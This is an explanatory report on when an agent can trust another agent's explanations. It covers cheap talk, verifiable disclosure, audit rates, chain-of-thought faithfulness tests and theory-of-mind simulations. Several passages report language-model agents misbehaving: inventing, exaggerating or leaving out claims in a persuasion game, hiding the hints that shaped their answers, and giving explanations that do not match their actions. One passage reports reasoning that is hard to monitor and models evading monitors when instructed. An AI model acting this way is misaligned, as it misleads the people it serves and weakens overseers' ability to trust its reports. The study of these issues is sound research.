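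People often make too little use of good advice, even when they have no elaborate theories about the adviser. In *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?*, Watson and Morgan tested whether vigilance is the reason, using an online task in which two players answered the same questions one after the other. A competitive incentive favoured dishonest advice and reduced the influence of the other player's advice. Some of the discounting therefore looks like a sensible response to a real risk. A player would be wrong to discount advice in the same way when its partner has nothing to gain from misleading it.

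Vigilance also takes effort. Sperber and colleagues note that people often rely on a general impression of someone's trustworthiness because judging it separately for each topic and occasion is hard work. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ToM4AI 2026*, advise engineers to take human biases in social inference more seriously because these biases foster trust and save computation. A buyer ordering 100 parts may reasonably skip the third level of reasoning.

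Under the Bayesian model, a buyer should sometimes believe even a wholly selfish supplier, as in the forwarder example, where the supplier's bonus depended on good advice. The buyer can therefore change the supplier's incentives instead of trying harder to guess its motives. Suppose the contract sets a small penalty for a delay that the supplier explains correctly and a large one for a false explanation. If this lowers a diverting supplier's probability of blaming the port from 0.9 to 0.4, then after hearing the same four-word explanation, the buyer should assign a probability of 59 per cent to a blocked supplier and 31 per cent to a diverting one. The penalty has this effect only if the buyer can sometimes find out what caused the delay.

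## Relying only on claims that can be checked

If the buyer can find out often enough what really caused a delay, it may not need to judge the supplier's character. A supplier that expects to lose more by lying than it gains will tell the truth whether it is benevolent or selfish. This holds for a new supplier with no record, and for one that reasons several levels deeper than the buyer, because it can't change the booking records by reasoning. Checking claims this way also avoids the objection that nobody can verify a mental state, since the buyer verifies dates, bookings and stock instead.

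The argument draws on two results from economics, one about messages that nobody can check and one about messages that can't be false.

### Messages that cost nothing

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't, and whose interests differ somewhat from the receiver's. Suppose the supplier knows how late the twelfth order will be, while the buyer thinks any delay from 0 to 10 days is equally likely. The buyer wants to plan for the actual delay. The supplier wants the buyer to plan for a delay 1.2 days shorter than the actual one, so that the buyer doesn't look for another supplier.

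The supplier can't usefully state the exact delay it expects. If the buyer believed the number, the supplier would subtract 1.2 days. If the buyer then added 1.2 days back, the supplier would subtract 2.4, and so on. The buyer can trust a vaguer message. At best, the supplier reports only whether the delay will be under or over 7.4 days, and the buyer plans for the middle of that range, which is 3.7 or 8.7 days. A supplier that expects a delay of exactly 7.4 days wants the buyer to plan for 6.2. Since 3.7 and 8.7 are both 2.5 days from 6.2, it doesn't mind which message it sends. It does better by saying "under" if it expects a shorter delay and "over" if it expects a longer one, so it has no reason to lie.

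Let b be the gap between what the two sides want, as a fraction of the whole range. If each side's loss grows with the square of the error, the largest possible number of intervals is

N = −1/2 + 1/2 × √(1 + 2/b), rounded up

and each interval is longer than its neighbour by 4b.

| Gap between supplier and buyer | b | Most intervals the supplier can report |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 days | 0.01 | 7 |
| 0.4 days | 0.04 | 4 |
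| 0.8 days | 0.08 | 3 |
| 1.2 days | 0.12 | 2 |
| 2.5 days or more | 0.25 or more | 1, so the message conveys nothing |

The model assumes that the sender knows the truth, that both sides know how far and in which direction their interests diverge, and that both reason correctly about each other. Sending a message does not itself make either side better or worse off, and the receiver can neither check messages nor commit in advance to how it will respond. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 4* that there is always another stable outcome, in which the messages are meaningless and the receiver ignores them. The numbers in the table are therefore upper limits.

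If the sender wants the same yes-or-no decision whatever the truth is, the only possible outcome is the meaningless one, in which the receiver learns nothing from the sender's messages. The buyer is roughly in this situation if every supplier just wants the next order. In the earlier example, the buyer learned something from "the port was closed" only because it expected careless suppliers to confess fairly often.

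Claims that can't be checked can still help when the sender has no stake in the answer. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and the buyer will take at most one. The seller earns the same from either, so it can credibly say which is better, which raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3.

Language models don't seem to exploit free messages as fully as they could. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as senders, using the first four values of b in the table. Leaving aside one model that kept breaking the message format, the models revealed between 1.8 and 4.5 times as much information as the theory's most informative outcome. They mostly stated the true number plus their own bias, and a receiver that knows the bias can subtract it. Telling them to maximise their own payoff made hardly any difference. But when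 the prompt told them how many intervals to use, the reasoning models named a correct interval in 20 to 99 per cent of their messages. They can therefore be strategically vague when told to, and the supplier's owner could tell the supplier to do this because the owner writes its prompt.

### When the supplier can withhold but not lie

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) considered a salesman with several pieces of data about his product. He can conceal any of them but can't misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration. Milgrom proved that the salesman ends up disclosing everything relevant to the purchase.

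Suppose the supplier holds a dated booking record, worth a score from 1 (booked far too late) to 5 (booked in good time), and the buyer thinks all five equally likely. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If every supplier kept quiet, the buyer would give a silent one the average score, 3. Suppliers with a 4 or 5 do better by showing their records.
2. The buyer now knows that a silent supplier has at most a 3, which makes the average 2. Suppliers with a 3 therefore show theirs.
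3. The average for silence falls to 1.5, so suppliers with a 2 show theirs as well.
4. Only suppliers with a 1 have nothing to gain by disclosure, so the buyer can treat silence as a 1.

The buyer has not seen a silent supplier's booking record but has still learned when the supplier booked. This works only if disclosure is free and the buyer can tell that something is missing. Milgrom notes that the buyer can in effect verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) add that the sender (here, the supplier) must always have the information, and the receiver (the buyer) must know this. If one supplier in five has no booking record for innocent reasons, the average score of silent suppliers settles at about 2.1, so suppliers with a 1 or a 2 can stay silent and pass as suppliers with no record.

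Silence can even be a sign of quality. Bond and Zeng (2018) cite a study in which the restaurants with the best hygiene ratings didn't disclose them, while restaurants with somewhat lower ratings disclosed theirs to stand out from those with worse ones. A buyer that always took silence as an admission of poor hygiene would have wrongly judged the best restaurants to be the worst.

### How often the buyer has to check

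*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes these two models as extremes of a continuum. Most explanations fall somewhere in the middle, because the supplier can lie but runs a risk when it does. Suppose a false explanation gains the supplier 6 if the buyer doesn't check it and costs it 20 if the buyer does, both compared with telling the truth. If the buyer checks with probability p, then

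expected gain from lying = (1 − p) × 6 − p × 20 = 6 − 26p

Lying is no longer profitable for the supplier once p, the probability that the buyer checks an explanation, exceeds 6/26, or about 23 per cent. The buyer can therefore leave three in four explanations unchecked, provided that the supplier can't predict which.

Bańka and Chudziak give a general version of this condition that includes the cost of producing each explanation. If the true explanation costs the supplier 1 more than the false one, because it has to dig out documents, the threshold rises to 7/26, or 27 per cent. (Their printed condition has the signs of the two costs reversed, which makes no difference when the costs are equal.)

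The calculation assumes that every check of a false explanation exposes it. If checks expose only 60 per cent of false explanations, the buyer has to check 38 per cent of all explanations. Checking whether the port closed would not deter the supplier from lying, however often the buyer did it, because the port could have closed even if the supplier diverted the goods. The buyer needs to check a claim that would be false if the goods had been diverted, such as the date they reached the port. It also has to be able to collect the penalty. If the supplier can abandon its name after losing only 5, deterring it takes a 55 per cent chance of exposure, so the buyer has good reason to ask for a deposit.

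Checks can help even without a penalty. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, analyse a listener who can check only one of two facts. In one example, each fact has a score between 0 and 1, and the listener should accept the speaker's request if the scores add up to at least 1. If the listener ignores the speaker, the best rule is to check the first score and accept if it is at least 1/2, which is wrong a quarter of the time. If the listener asks the speaker to point to a score of at least 2/3, checks it, and accepts only if the score is that high, the error rate falls to a sixth. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule does better. The buyer could use this rule if it had time to contact only one of the supplier's two other customers.

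In that example, picking the fact at random raises the error rate back to a quarter. Random choice does better in another example, where a lawyer claims that two witnesses contradict each other. Each witness could have given any of several accounts, and the judge can investigate only one witness.

### A trader and a risk manager

Bańka and Chudziak tested checkable explanations on two agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A Trader proposes a financial position, and a Risk Manager accepts or rejects it. Only the Trader knows how the position compares with the limits that both agents know, and whether it is a hedge, which offsets an existing risk, or a speculation.

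The Trader can attach four types of structured claims: its intent, its confidence, whether the risk is within the limit, and whether the net delta is within bounds. Delta measures how much the position's value moves with the price of the underlying asset. The Trader also adds a text of up to 60 words, but the Risk Manager's decision depends mainly on the claims.

The Risk Manager audits each proposal with probability q. Its audit budget B is the number of claim types it checks, and if B is less than four, it picks the types at random. It accepts a proposal that passes the audit and rejects one that fails. Without an audit, it accepts only if the structured claims are in order or the reported figures are comfortably inside the limits.

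Bańka and Chudziak compared a Trader that attached claims to its proposed action with one that submitted only the action, running 1,000 episodes for each setting. The Trader gained 1 for an approved proposal and lost 2 for a failed audit, and audits covered all four claims. About half the proposals were borderline, meaning they were genuine hedges that complied with the limits but came within 8 per cent of them. With claims, the Risk Manager approved more than 96 per cent of borderline proposals at every audit rate. Without claims, it approved about 9 per cent when it never audited and none when it always did. The table shows welfare in the borderline cases, calculated as the sum of both agents' payoffs after deductions for writing and auditing.

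| Audit rate (q) | Welfare with claims | Welfare without claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.64 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 1.64 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 1.61 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 1.61 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 1.58 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 1.54 | −0.07 |

Approvals collapsed because the Risk Manager's rule required it to reject whatever it couldn't check, and borderline proposals without claims gave it nothing to check. It approved a few proposals because their figures seemed comfortably safe, but an audit stopped it from approving proposals on that basis. Every borderline proposal it rejected was compliant.

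The Risk Manager resembles Milgrom's sceptical buyer, who can learn from a salesman's silence because the salesman chooses what to conceal. But the Trader without claims had no way to attach any, so the lack of claims revealed nothing about its proposal. The comparison therefore measures how much is lost under a strict rule that nobody can satisfy. It still supports giving a blocked supplier some way to clear itself, which a buyer that distrusts every excuse can't offer.

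It is much less clear whether the audits deterred lying. In a second set of tests, Bańka and Chudziak kept the audit rate at 0.3 and varied either the incentives or the number of claims checked. A bad approval is an accepted proposal that breaks the limits.

| Setting | Audits failed | Bad approvals | Borderline approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain 1, penalty 2 | 20% | 0.2% | 97% |
| Gain 2, penalty 1 | 20% | 0.4% | 99% |
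| Gain 1, penalty 4 | 17% | 0.0% | 96% |
| One claim checked | 0% | 0.6% | 99% |
| Two claims checked | 22% | 1.2% | 98% |
| Four claims checked | 26% | 1.0% | 98% |

Bańka and Chudziak conclude that the prospect of a random check on one claim discourages lying in all of them. Their own condition for deterring lies makes this doubtful. Ignoring the cost of writing, the detection rate must be 33 per cent when the gain from lying is 1 and the penalty is 2, and 67 per cent when the gain is 2 and the penalty is 1. Auditing 30 per cent of proposals can't achieve either rate, so lying should have been worthwhile in both settings, yet bad approvals were very rare. They also stayed below 1 per cent in the first set of tests when there were no audits.

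A simpler explanation is that GPT-4.1 seldom tried to get a bad proposal accepted. The failed audits don't show whether it did, because an audit also fails when the Trader honestly reports a figure that breaks a limit. Bańka and Chudziak acknowledge that the results may depend on the model and the prompts. They also didn't test a Trader that explained itself only in free text, so their experiment doesn't separate the benefit of a checkable format from the benefit of the extra information.

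### What checks miss

The Risk Manager could audit the Trader's intent because the simulation had recorded it. A real buyer has no such record. A delivery note may show that the buyer's parts went to another customer, but not whether the supplier sold them for a higher price or its warehouse mixed up two labels. If the supplier promises to prioritize the next order, the buyer has to decide whether to rely on the promise before the order is due, when it cannot yet be checked. The buyer can attach a penalty to the promise, but the penalty would only compensate it for a late delivery.

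A supplier can also mislead with true claims. Milgrom analysed a buyer that can take in only a few of the salesman's facts, and found that the salesman reports the most favourable ones. If the supplier has ten customer reports and shows the best three, the buyer can infer that the other seven are no better than the worst of those three, but only if it knows there are ten. Milgrom suggests that a model could make the number uncertain, but doesn't develop such a model.

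Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein observed this kind of selection between language models in *Verification Required* (2026). In their game, a sender describes a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car with 12 or 24 attributes, half of which the receiver can check. The receiver can make only a few checks, at most eight. Each claim lowers the sender's payoff, and a false claim lowers it further if a definitive check exposes it. In one comparison, Grok 4.1 Fast was the sender and GPT-5 mini the receiver. With no checks and no deduction for making claims, the sender invented and exaggerated far more. When the receiver instead saw the true value of every attribute the sender mentioned, the sender largely stopped inventing claims but left out unfavourable attributes.

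The receiver's estimates were most accurate when it saw the true values and least accurate when it couldn't check anything. Omission therefore did less damage than lying, although the sender, unlike Milgrom's salesman, didn't disclose everything. Mentioning an attribute normally lowers the sender's payoff in this game, so the sender may have an innocent reason for leaving one out.

Checking also takes time and money. Car B can't audit Car A's sensor log before deciding whether to brake. In Mahmud and colleagues' tournament, Grok 4.1 Fast was the most accurate receiver in the smaller game, but Gemini 3 Flash scored better overall because it spent less on checks. The researchers then told Grok how often the best-performing receivers had checked each claim, and capped its budget at 25 per cent above theirs. In the larger game, this cut Grok's checking costs by about 19 per cent without making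 its estimates worse.

Many checks are also unreliable. Silva (2024), in *Information transmission in persuasion models with imperfect verification*, finds that when a check gives only a signal correlated with what the agent knows, the decision maker may gain nothing by listening to the agent. Whether listening helps depends on how the signal and the agent's knowledge are related.

### The supplier's interests again

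Checking only some explanations can still deter lies about things the buyer can check. In the late-delivery example, checking about one in four is enough. But the 6 in that calculation is itself an estimate of the supplier's interests. In the table, the penalty stays at 20 and only the supplier's gain from a lie changes.

| Gain from a successful lie | Chance of exposure above which lying doesn't pay |
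|---|---|
| 2 | 9% |
| 6 | 23% |
| 15 | 43% |
| 40 | 67% |

A buyer that checks a quarter of all explanations deters the first two suppliers but not the others. A saboteur gains from the buyer's losses, so it could belong in the last row even if it earns nothing from the lie. The calculation also assumes that the supplier weighs gains against losses. An agent that sends a stock excuse without looking into the delay doesn't do this.

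This takes less work than reconstructing the supplier's beliefs and plans, because the buyer needs only a rough upper limit on how much the supplier could gain by lying, which it can often estimate from prices. If prices in the other market are well above the contract price in busy periods, the buyer should check more of the excuses the supplier gives then.

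## Do agents' explanations match their beliefs and actions?

A buyer that copies "the port was closed" into its model of the supplier needs the supplier's explanations to usually give the real reasons. A buyer using the other approaches needs this less, because it relies on the supplier's record, its likely motives or documents the buyer can check. How often explanations are faithful depends largely on how the supplier produces them.

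### Explanations from a log and from a language model

A BDI agent can take its explanation directly from its log, as Car A did. *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents* (Yan, Burattini et al., 2025) describes how this works for agents written in the programming language Jason. The platform automatically logs events as it runs the agent, so the programmer doesn't have to choose what to record. Another program turns the log into a narrative, a list of sentences describing the relevant events. If somebody asks about one event, the explanation lists the earlier events that are causally linked to it. For the late delivery, the explanation might be that the supplier came to believe the port was closed and then adopted a plan to wait.

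Every sentence in such an explanation corresponds to something that happened in the program, but the explanation can still leave out what matters. Yan and colleagues let whoever designs the explanations define a causal link, and note that the quality of the explanations depends on that definition. With a narrow definition, an explanation might stop at the plan to wait and omit that the supplier had first sold the goods. The prototype can describe events in terms of Jason code or of beliefs, goals and plans. It can't yet explain them in terms of what the system does for its users, which is probably what a buyer would want, because the log doesn't contain the necessary business knowledge.

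The supplier also has to send the explanation that its log supports. A programmer could give a BDI supplier a plan that answers every complaint by blaming the port. The log would accurately record that the supplier carried out this plan, but the buyer would receive only the excuse.

A language model has no comparable list of reasons to look up. When someone asks it why it did something, it generates new text, as it would for any other question. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This text can affect the answer because the model reads it while writing the answer, but it may leave out other things that affected the answer.

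### What poker-playing agents say, believe and do

Wang compared the explanations, beliefs and actions of language models in TriEx, an experiment with no-limit Texas Hold'em. In this form of poker, players hold private cards and bet in up to four rounds as shared cards appear on the table. Six models, including GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, played against each other and against five simple programs with fixed styles, such as one that calls often but rarely raises. They played 50 matches of 30 hands each.

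The experiment recorded three views of each decision:

- The agent's own account is a short explanation, with a list of claims in a fixed format, that the agent writes before it acts.
- Its stated beliefs about others are scores for each opponent on five traits, such as aggressiveness and risk tolerance. The agent updates them after each hand and sees them when it decides.
- The outside assessment comes from a second language model, the auditor, and from a program with fixed rules. Both can use figures from the game, such as the agent's estimated chance of winning.

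The auditor flagged an explanation as rationalised if it contradicted the action, gave an implausible reason or left out a relevant belief. It flagged 43 per cent of the explanations across 2,427 decisions.

| Decisions | Number | Flagged as rationalised |
|---|---|---|
| Before any shared cards | 1,533 | 31% |
| Three shared cards | 411 | 61% |
| Four shared cards | 291 | 64% |
| Five shared cards | 192 | 65% |
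| Low-risk actions | 2,149 | 38% |
| High-risk actions | 278 | 77% |

The figure also varied between models, from 29 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 55 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini. Wang concludes that explanations become less faithful as decisions become more complex. This would be a problem for a buyer, which mostly needs explanations for unusual and costly events.

But the auditor measured whether an explanation fitted the action and the state of the game, not whether it gave the reasons that produced the action. An agent that misjudges its chances, reports that estimate honestly and bets accordingly may look as if it is rationalising. An agent that hides its real reason behind a sensible story would pass the audit. The auditors were also least reliable in difficult positions. Their scores correlated with a rule-based check at 0.37 to 0.46 when the agent held a weak hand, but at only 0.06 to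 0.22 when it held a strong one. Some of the increase after the shared cards appear may therefore be due to auditor error. The rule-based check is no better for judging risky decisions, since it flagged all 278 high-risk actions.

The stated beliefs were fairly accurate about visible behaviour. The models soon agreed on which of the fixed-style opponents were more aggressive, but they kept disagreeing about risk tolerance after watching the same play. Wang suggests that the models mean different things by "risk". An agent can copy another agent's report only if both mean the same thing by its terms, and here even models that follow identical instructions may not.

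To test whether these beliefs affected the agents' play, Wang changed a single score in an agent's profile of an opponent, for example from 0.5 to 0.92, and asked for the decision again. The agents chose a different action about 26 per cent of the time, but they also sometimes did so when asked again with nothing altered. For aggressiveness, the action changed about 25 per cent of the time on average across the six models, whether or not the score was altered.

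Wang replies that the changes after an altered belief went in the expected direction 88 to 89 per cent of the time, whereas random variation should have no direction. The plain reruns have no matching figure, though, and some of the detailed results fit this reply poorly. DeepSeek-V3.2 folded about five percentage points less often whether its opponent's aggressiveness score went up or down. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the agents act on the beliefs they state. If a supplier's actions hardly depend on its stated beliefs, recording those beliefs won't help a buyer much in predicting its actions.

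### Planted hints

Experiments can get closer than poker to showing what caused a decision, because the experimenter can plant a cause. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to one answer. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had presumably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its reasoning acknowledged this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. When training led models to exploit hints more often for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

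Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each of six types of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. One hint, for example, attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, and another to a stolen answer key. The hints written out in words changed 10,276 answers, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 per cent (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9 per cent (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale), and model size explained very little of the difference.

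The type of hint mattered a good deal:

| What the hint told the model | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had given this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question listed this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

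The models disclosed rule-breaking more readily than deference to an expert or to their own past answers. Young cites a sharper contrast from Cornish and Rogers, who tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent. So a buyer can't assume that a supplier that admits one kind of influence will admit the others.

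The rates also depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. A second method accepted any reasoning that contained certain key phrases and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of models. With this method, the overall rate was 82.6 per cent instead of 69.7, and the rate for the professor was 97.3 instead of 53.9. Models evidently often mentioned the professor without saying that they were relying on him. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in this study, nearly twice its score in the earlier one. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

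For a receiving agent, the most important result is that the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5 per cent of their reasoning texts but in only 28.6 per cent of their final answers, by a rough keyword count. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93 per cent of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. Young interprets this as suppression, but the models may have omitted the hint simply because the prompt asked them to select an answer, not to list what had influenced them. Either way, an agent that receives only the final answer misses most of the disclosures.

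*Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) found the same gap with a different method. It used a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, to detect whether the hint had driven the answer. When it had, Qwen3-8B's full output acknowledged the hint in 91 to 93 per cent of cases, but its final answer did so in only 24 to 41 per cent.

### What a hint test can establish

A hint test includes a cause that the experimenter knows about, which an ordinary explanation lacks. If the answer changes to match the hint and the text never mentions the hint, the text has left out something that affected the answer, though an occasional answer may change by chance, as the poker reruns suggest. The test doesn't show that the reasons in the text are false, since a model may start from the professor's opinion and then find a real argument for the same answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not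 Explainability?* (2025) argues on similar grounds that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

A mention doesn't prove influence either. Qwen3-8B's output discussed the hint in about two thirds of all cases. In 60 per cent of all cases, it discussed the hint even though the probe found no reliance on it, so roughly nine in ten mentions were of a hint that apparently made no difference. A model could score perfectly on disclosure by listing every possible influence, but that list would be useless to a buyer. If a supplier always mentioned the port, the weather, its workload and a rival customer, the buyer couldn't tell which was the real cause.

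Multiple-choice questions may also underestimate how faithful reasoning is on harder tasks, because a model that can answer at once doesn't need to work anything out in writing. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether models rely on their written reasoning by adding mistakes to it or rewording it and seeing whether the answer changed. On some tasks the models relied heavily on the text, and on others they mostly ignored it. Later studies cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task.

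This is encouraging for complicated decisions, but *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports cases in which a model needed its written reasoning and the text still didn't reveal what influenced the model. The experiments used harmless behaviours and models with at most 31 billion parameters, so they don't show how often this happens in larger models that have a reason to hide what influenced them. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, according to the model card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI also reported there that such models could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, a finding based largely on tests that instructed the models to do so.

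None of these tests involved a second agent with money at stake, so the models had no commercial motive to hide that they had followed a hint. Their explanations still left out causes at the rates reported, and a supplier that wants another order has a commercial motive in addition to whatever produced those omissions.

### Explanations from execution traces

Another way to explain a language-model agent is to ignore its account of itself and work from its execution trace, the log of its actions, its notes, the tools it called and what they returned. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, present a method that in effect gives such an agent something like a BDI agent's log. It divides the user's request into separate requirements, such as "find out whether the port is open". For each requirement, at each step, it then asks three yes-or-no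 questions:

1. Does the agent's next action treat the requirement as settled?
2. Does anything the agent itself wrote, such as a note or a search query, support this?
3. Does anything that came back from a tool support it?

A language model proposes the answers and must point to the part of the trace that supports each "yes". Ordinary code then discards any answer whose pointer is missing or leads to the wrong kind of entry. Four of the eight possible combinations of answers are mismatches between what the agent had evidence for and what it did. The last column gives examples involving the supplier.

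| Mismatch | Treated as settled | Own text supports it | Tools support it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded | Yes | No | No | It reports that the port is closed without having checked |
| Missed internal evidence | No | Yes | No | It has noted that the port is closed but keeps looking for the answer |
| Missed external evidence | No | No | Yes | It has received the harbour notice but acts as if it hadn't |
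| Missed recognition | No | Yes | Yes | It has received the notice and noted what it says, but still acts as if it didn't know |

A buyer would care most about the ungrounded case, where an agent gives a stock excuse without having looked into the delay. The method would miss some of these excuses because it counts a requirement as grounded if the agent's own text supports it. A supplier that had written "the port must be closed" in its notes would pass without having asked anyone.

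Vineis and colleagues applied the method to 548 traces from three agents that answered research questions. They showed that it can find such mismatches but didn't report how often each one occurred. To test the accuracy of the method's reports, they compared them with reports that human annotators wrote in the same format for 32 of the traces. The method's reports reproduced 82 per cent of the annotators' entries, compared with 6 per cent when the same language model filled in the format in one go. One wrong detail made a whole entry count as wrong, so part of this difference reflects how hard the format was to fill in.

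The plain-language explanations are a fairer comparison. Human evaluators judged 46 per cent of the explanations unfaithful when a language model wrote them from the trace alone, and none unfaithful when they were written from the method's reports. The explainer had the full trace of another agent's work and no reason to mislead anyone. A language-model supplier that honestly explains itself from its own trace may therefore get its reasons wrong quite often.

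A language-model buyer may not notice a flawed explanation. An automated judge was satisfied with the overall quality of 83 per cent of the explanations that came straight from the trace, while human evaluators were satisfied with 22 per cent. The judge did much better on faithfulness, for which it compared each explanation with the method's report on the same trace. It caught 14 of the 16 explanations that humans had judged unfaithful. This suggests that a receiver should, where possible, compare an explanation with a structured record instead of judging how convincing the explanation sounds.

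However, the method depends on a good enough record. Its accuracy was about 90 per cent for an agent whose traces included its tool calls, but 64 per cent for one whose traces mainly contained its own reasoning. A supplier also controls its own log and may edit or withhold it.

### What a receiver may assume

If the buyer knows that the supplier is a BDI agent whose messages come from its execution log, it can treat an explanation as a faithful report of the supplier's beliefs, goals and plans. The buyer still has to allow for mistaken beliefs and omitted causes. If it knows only that the supplier is a BDI agent, it can't assume much about whether the explanation is faithful, because the explanation could come from a plan for handling complaints.

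When the supplier is a language model, the buyer should treat its explanation as evidence whose strength varies widely with the model, the kind of cause and the part of the output the buyer can see. The table shows the buyer's first calculation again, still starting from a 50 per cent chance that the supplier was blocked, but with disclosure rates from the hint tests instead of the assumed 80 per cent.

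| Disclosure rate | Where it comes from | Probability of a blocked supplier after "the port was closed" |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning | 57% |
| 29% | Final answers of Young's 12 models | 58% |
| 70% | Reasoning of Young's 12 models | 77% |
| 90% | Reasoning of Young's most open model | 91% |

The second row is closest to the buyer's position, because the supplier sends a message but does not share its reasoning. A rate from quiz questions is a poor guide to a commercial dispute, so these figures mainly show how much depends on a rate that nobody has measured in such disputes.

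To measure how well explanations match causes, experimenters could run language-model suppliers in a simulated market and cause the delays themselves, by closing a port, misleading a supplier about a timetable or offering it a better price. They would rerun each case many times without the cause to confirm that it had produced the delay. Then they would count how often the suppliers gave the buyer each explanation, both when telling the truth would lose them the next order and when it wouldn't. These counts would estimate the probability of each explanation under each cause, which the buyer has so far had to guess. They would also reveal suppliers that mention the port whether or not it caused the delay, which a disclosure rate alone can't do.

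These counts wouldn't show whether a supplier is concealing the cause or has lost track of it, but evidence from inside the model could help. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites a finding by Mirtaheri and Belkin that probes can predict, before a model writes any reasoning, whether it will use a hint, and that they do so as well as a monitor that reads the whole text. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, translate a model's internal activity into words at each step of its reasoning and train a classifier to detect where the reasoning diverges from that activity. A buyer can't normally look inside another company's model, so someone else would have to run such tests and repeat them whenever the supplier switched models.

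## Does modelling another agent's mind improve decisions?

Modelling a supplier's beliefs and goals takes a buyer more work than keeping a tally of past orders. The extra work is worthwhile only if it leads to better decisions, so even a perfect understanding of the supplier doesn't help a buyer that would have placed the same order without it.

### "I think that you think"

Simulations give the cleanest measurements, because the experimenter can give one agent a level of theory of mind that its opponent lacks. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, did this with simple programs that played four competitive games, including rock-paper-scissors.

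- A zero-order agent looks only at what its opponent has done. It expects paper again and plays scissors.
- A first-order agent asks what it would do in its opponent's place. The opponent has seen it play paper and should answer with scissors, so it plays rock.
- A second-order agent assumes that its opponent reasons in the first-order way. The opponent has mostly played paper, so it expects the agent to answer with scissors and will play rock. The agent therefore plays paper.

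The zero-order agent holds a probability for each move its opponent might make. After each game, it multiplies all of these probabilities by 1 − λ, where λ is its learning speed, and then adds λ to the probability of the move it has just seen. The learning speed works much like the forgetting factor in a reputation score.

Higher-order agents keep this record too and add a prediction from each further level. They start with no confidence in these predictions. An agent's confidence in a level rises when that level's prediction is right and no lower level made the same prediction, and falls when the prediction is wrong. If the opponent turns out not to be reasoning about anyone, the agent can therefore fall back on its record.

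In Limited Bidding, the second game in the table, each player has five tokens worth 1 to 5. Each player bids one token per round, the higher token wins, and nobody can use a token twice.

| Match | Rock-paper-scissors | Limited Bidding |
|---|---|---|
| First order against zero order | First order wins clearly | First order wins clearly |
| Second order against first order | Second order wins by slightly less | Second order wins, by 0.13 less on a scale from −1 to 1 |
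| Third order against second order | Third order wins by a small margin | Third order barely wins |
| Fourth order against third order | Whichever agent learns faster wins | Usually a tie |

The drop at the third level occurs partly because the second-order opponent can't model a third-order agent. All its predictions fail, so it goes back to playing from its record. When the third-order agent tries to exploit this, the opponent detects the pattern and starts reasoning again. This repeated switching makes the opponent hard to predict. The drop persisted in a version of the game with five moves instead of three.

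Theory of mind also helped less when a player often had two equally good replies, because the other player couldn't tell which it would pick. Modelling the opponent works best when the opponent reliably makes the single best choice, which a supplier may not do.

In all four games one player's gain is the other's loss, but a buyer and a supplier can both profit from an order. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2014), in *Agent-Based Models for Higher-Order Theory of Mind*, found much the same pattern in a trading game. First-order agents made better trades, second-order agents did better still by considering what their competitors might offer, and further levels added little. A buyer that considers what the supplier thinks, and perhaps what the supplier thinks the buyer thinks, probably gets most of the benefit.

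### When a record is enough

Each added level also takes up memory, which a zero-order agent could use to keep a more detailed record. In *The Advantage of Higher-Order Theory of Mind*, De Weerd and Verheij tested this in Limited Bidding by giving a zero-order agent a record in which its expectations also depended on the token it had last played in the same situation. This agent stored expectations for 605 situations and remembered 226 of its own moves, while its second-order opponent needed room for 678 expectations.

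The record keeper averaged −0.20 on a scale from −3 to 3. It lost even though its opponent, the second-order agent, wrongly modelled it as an agent with an ordinary record.

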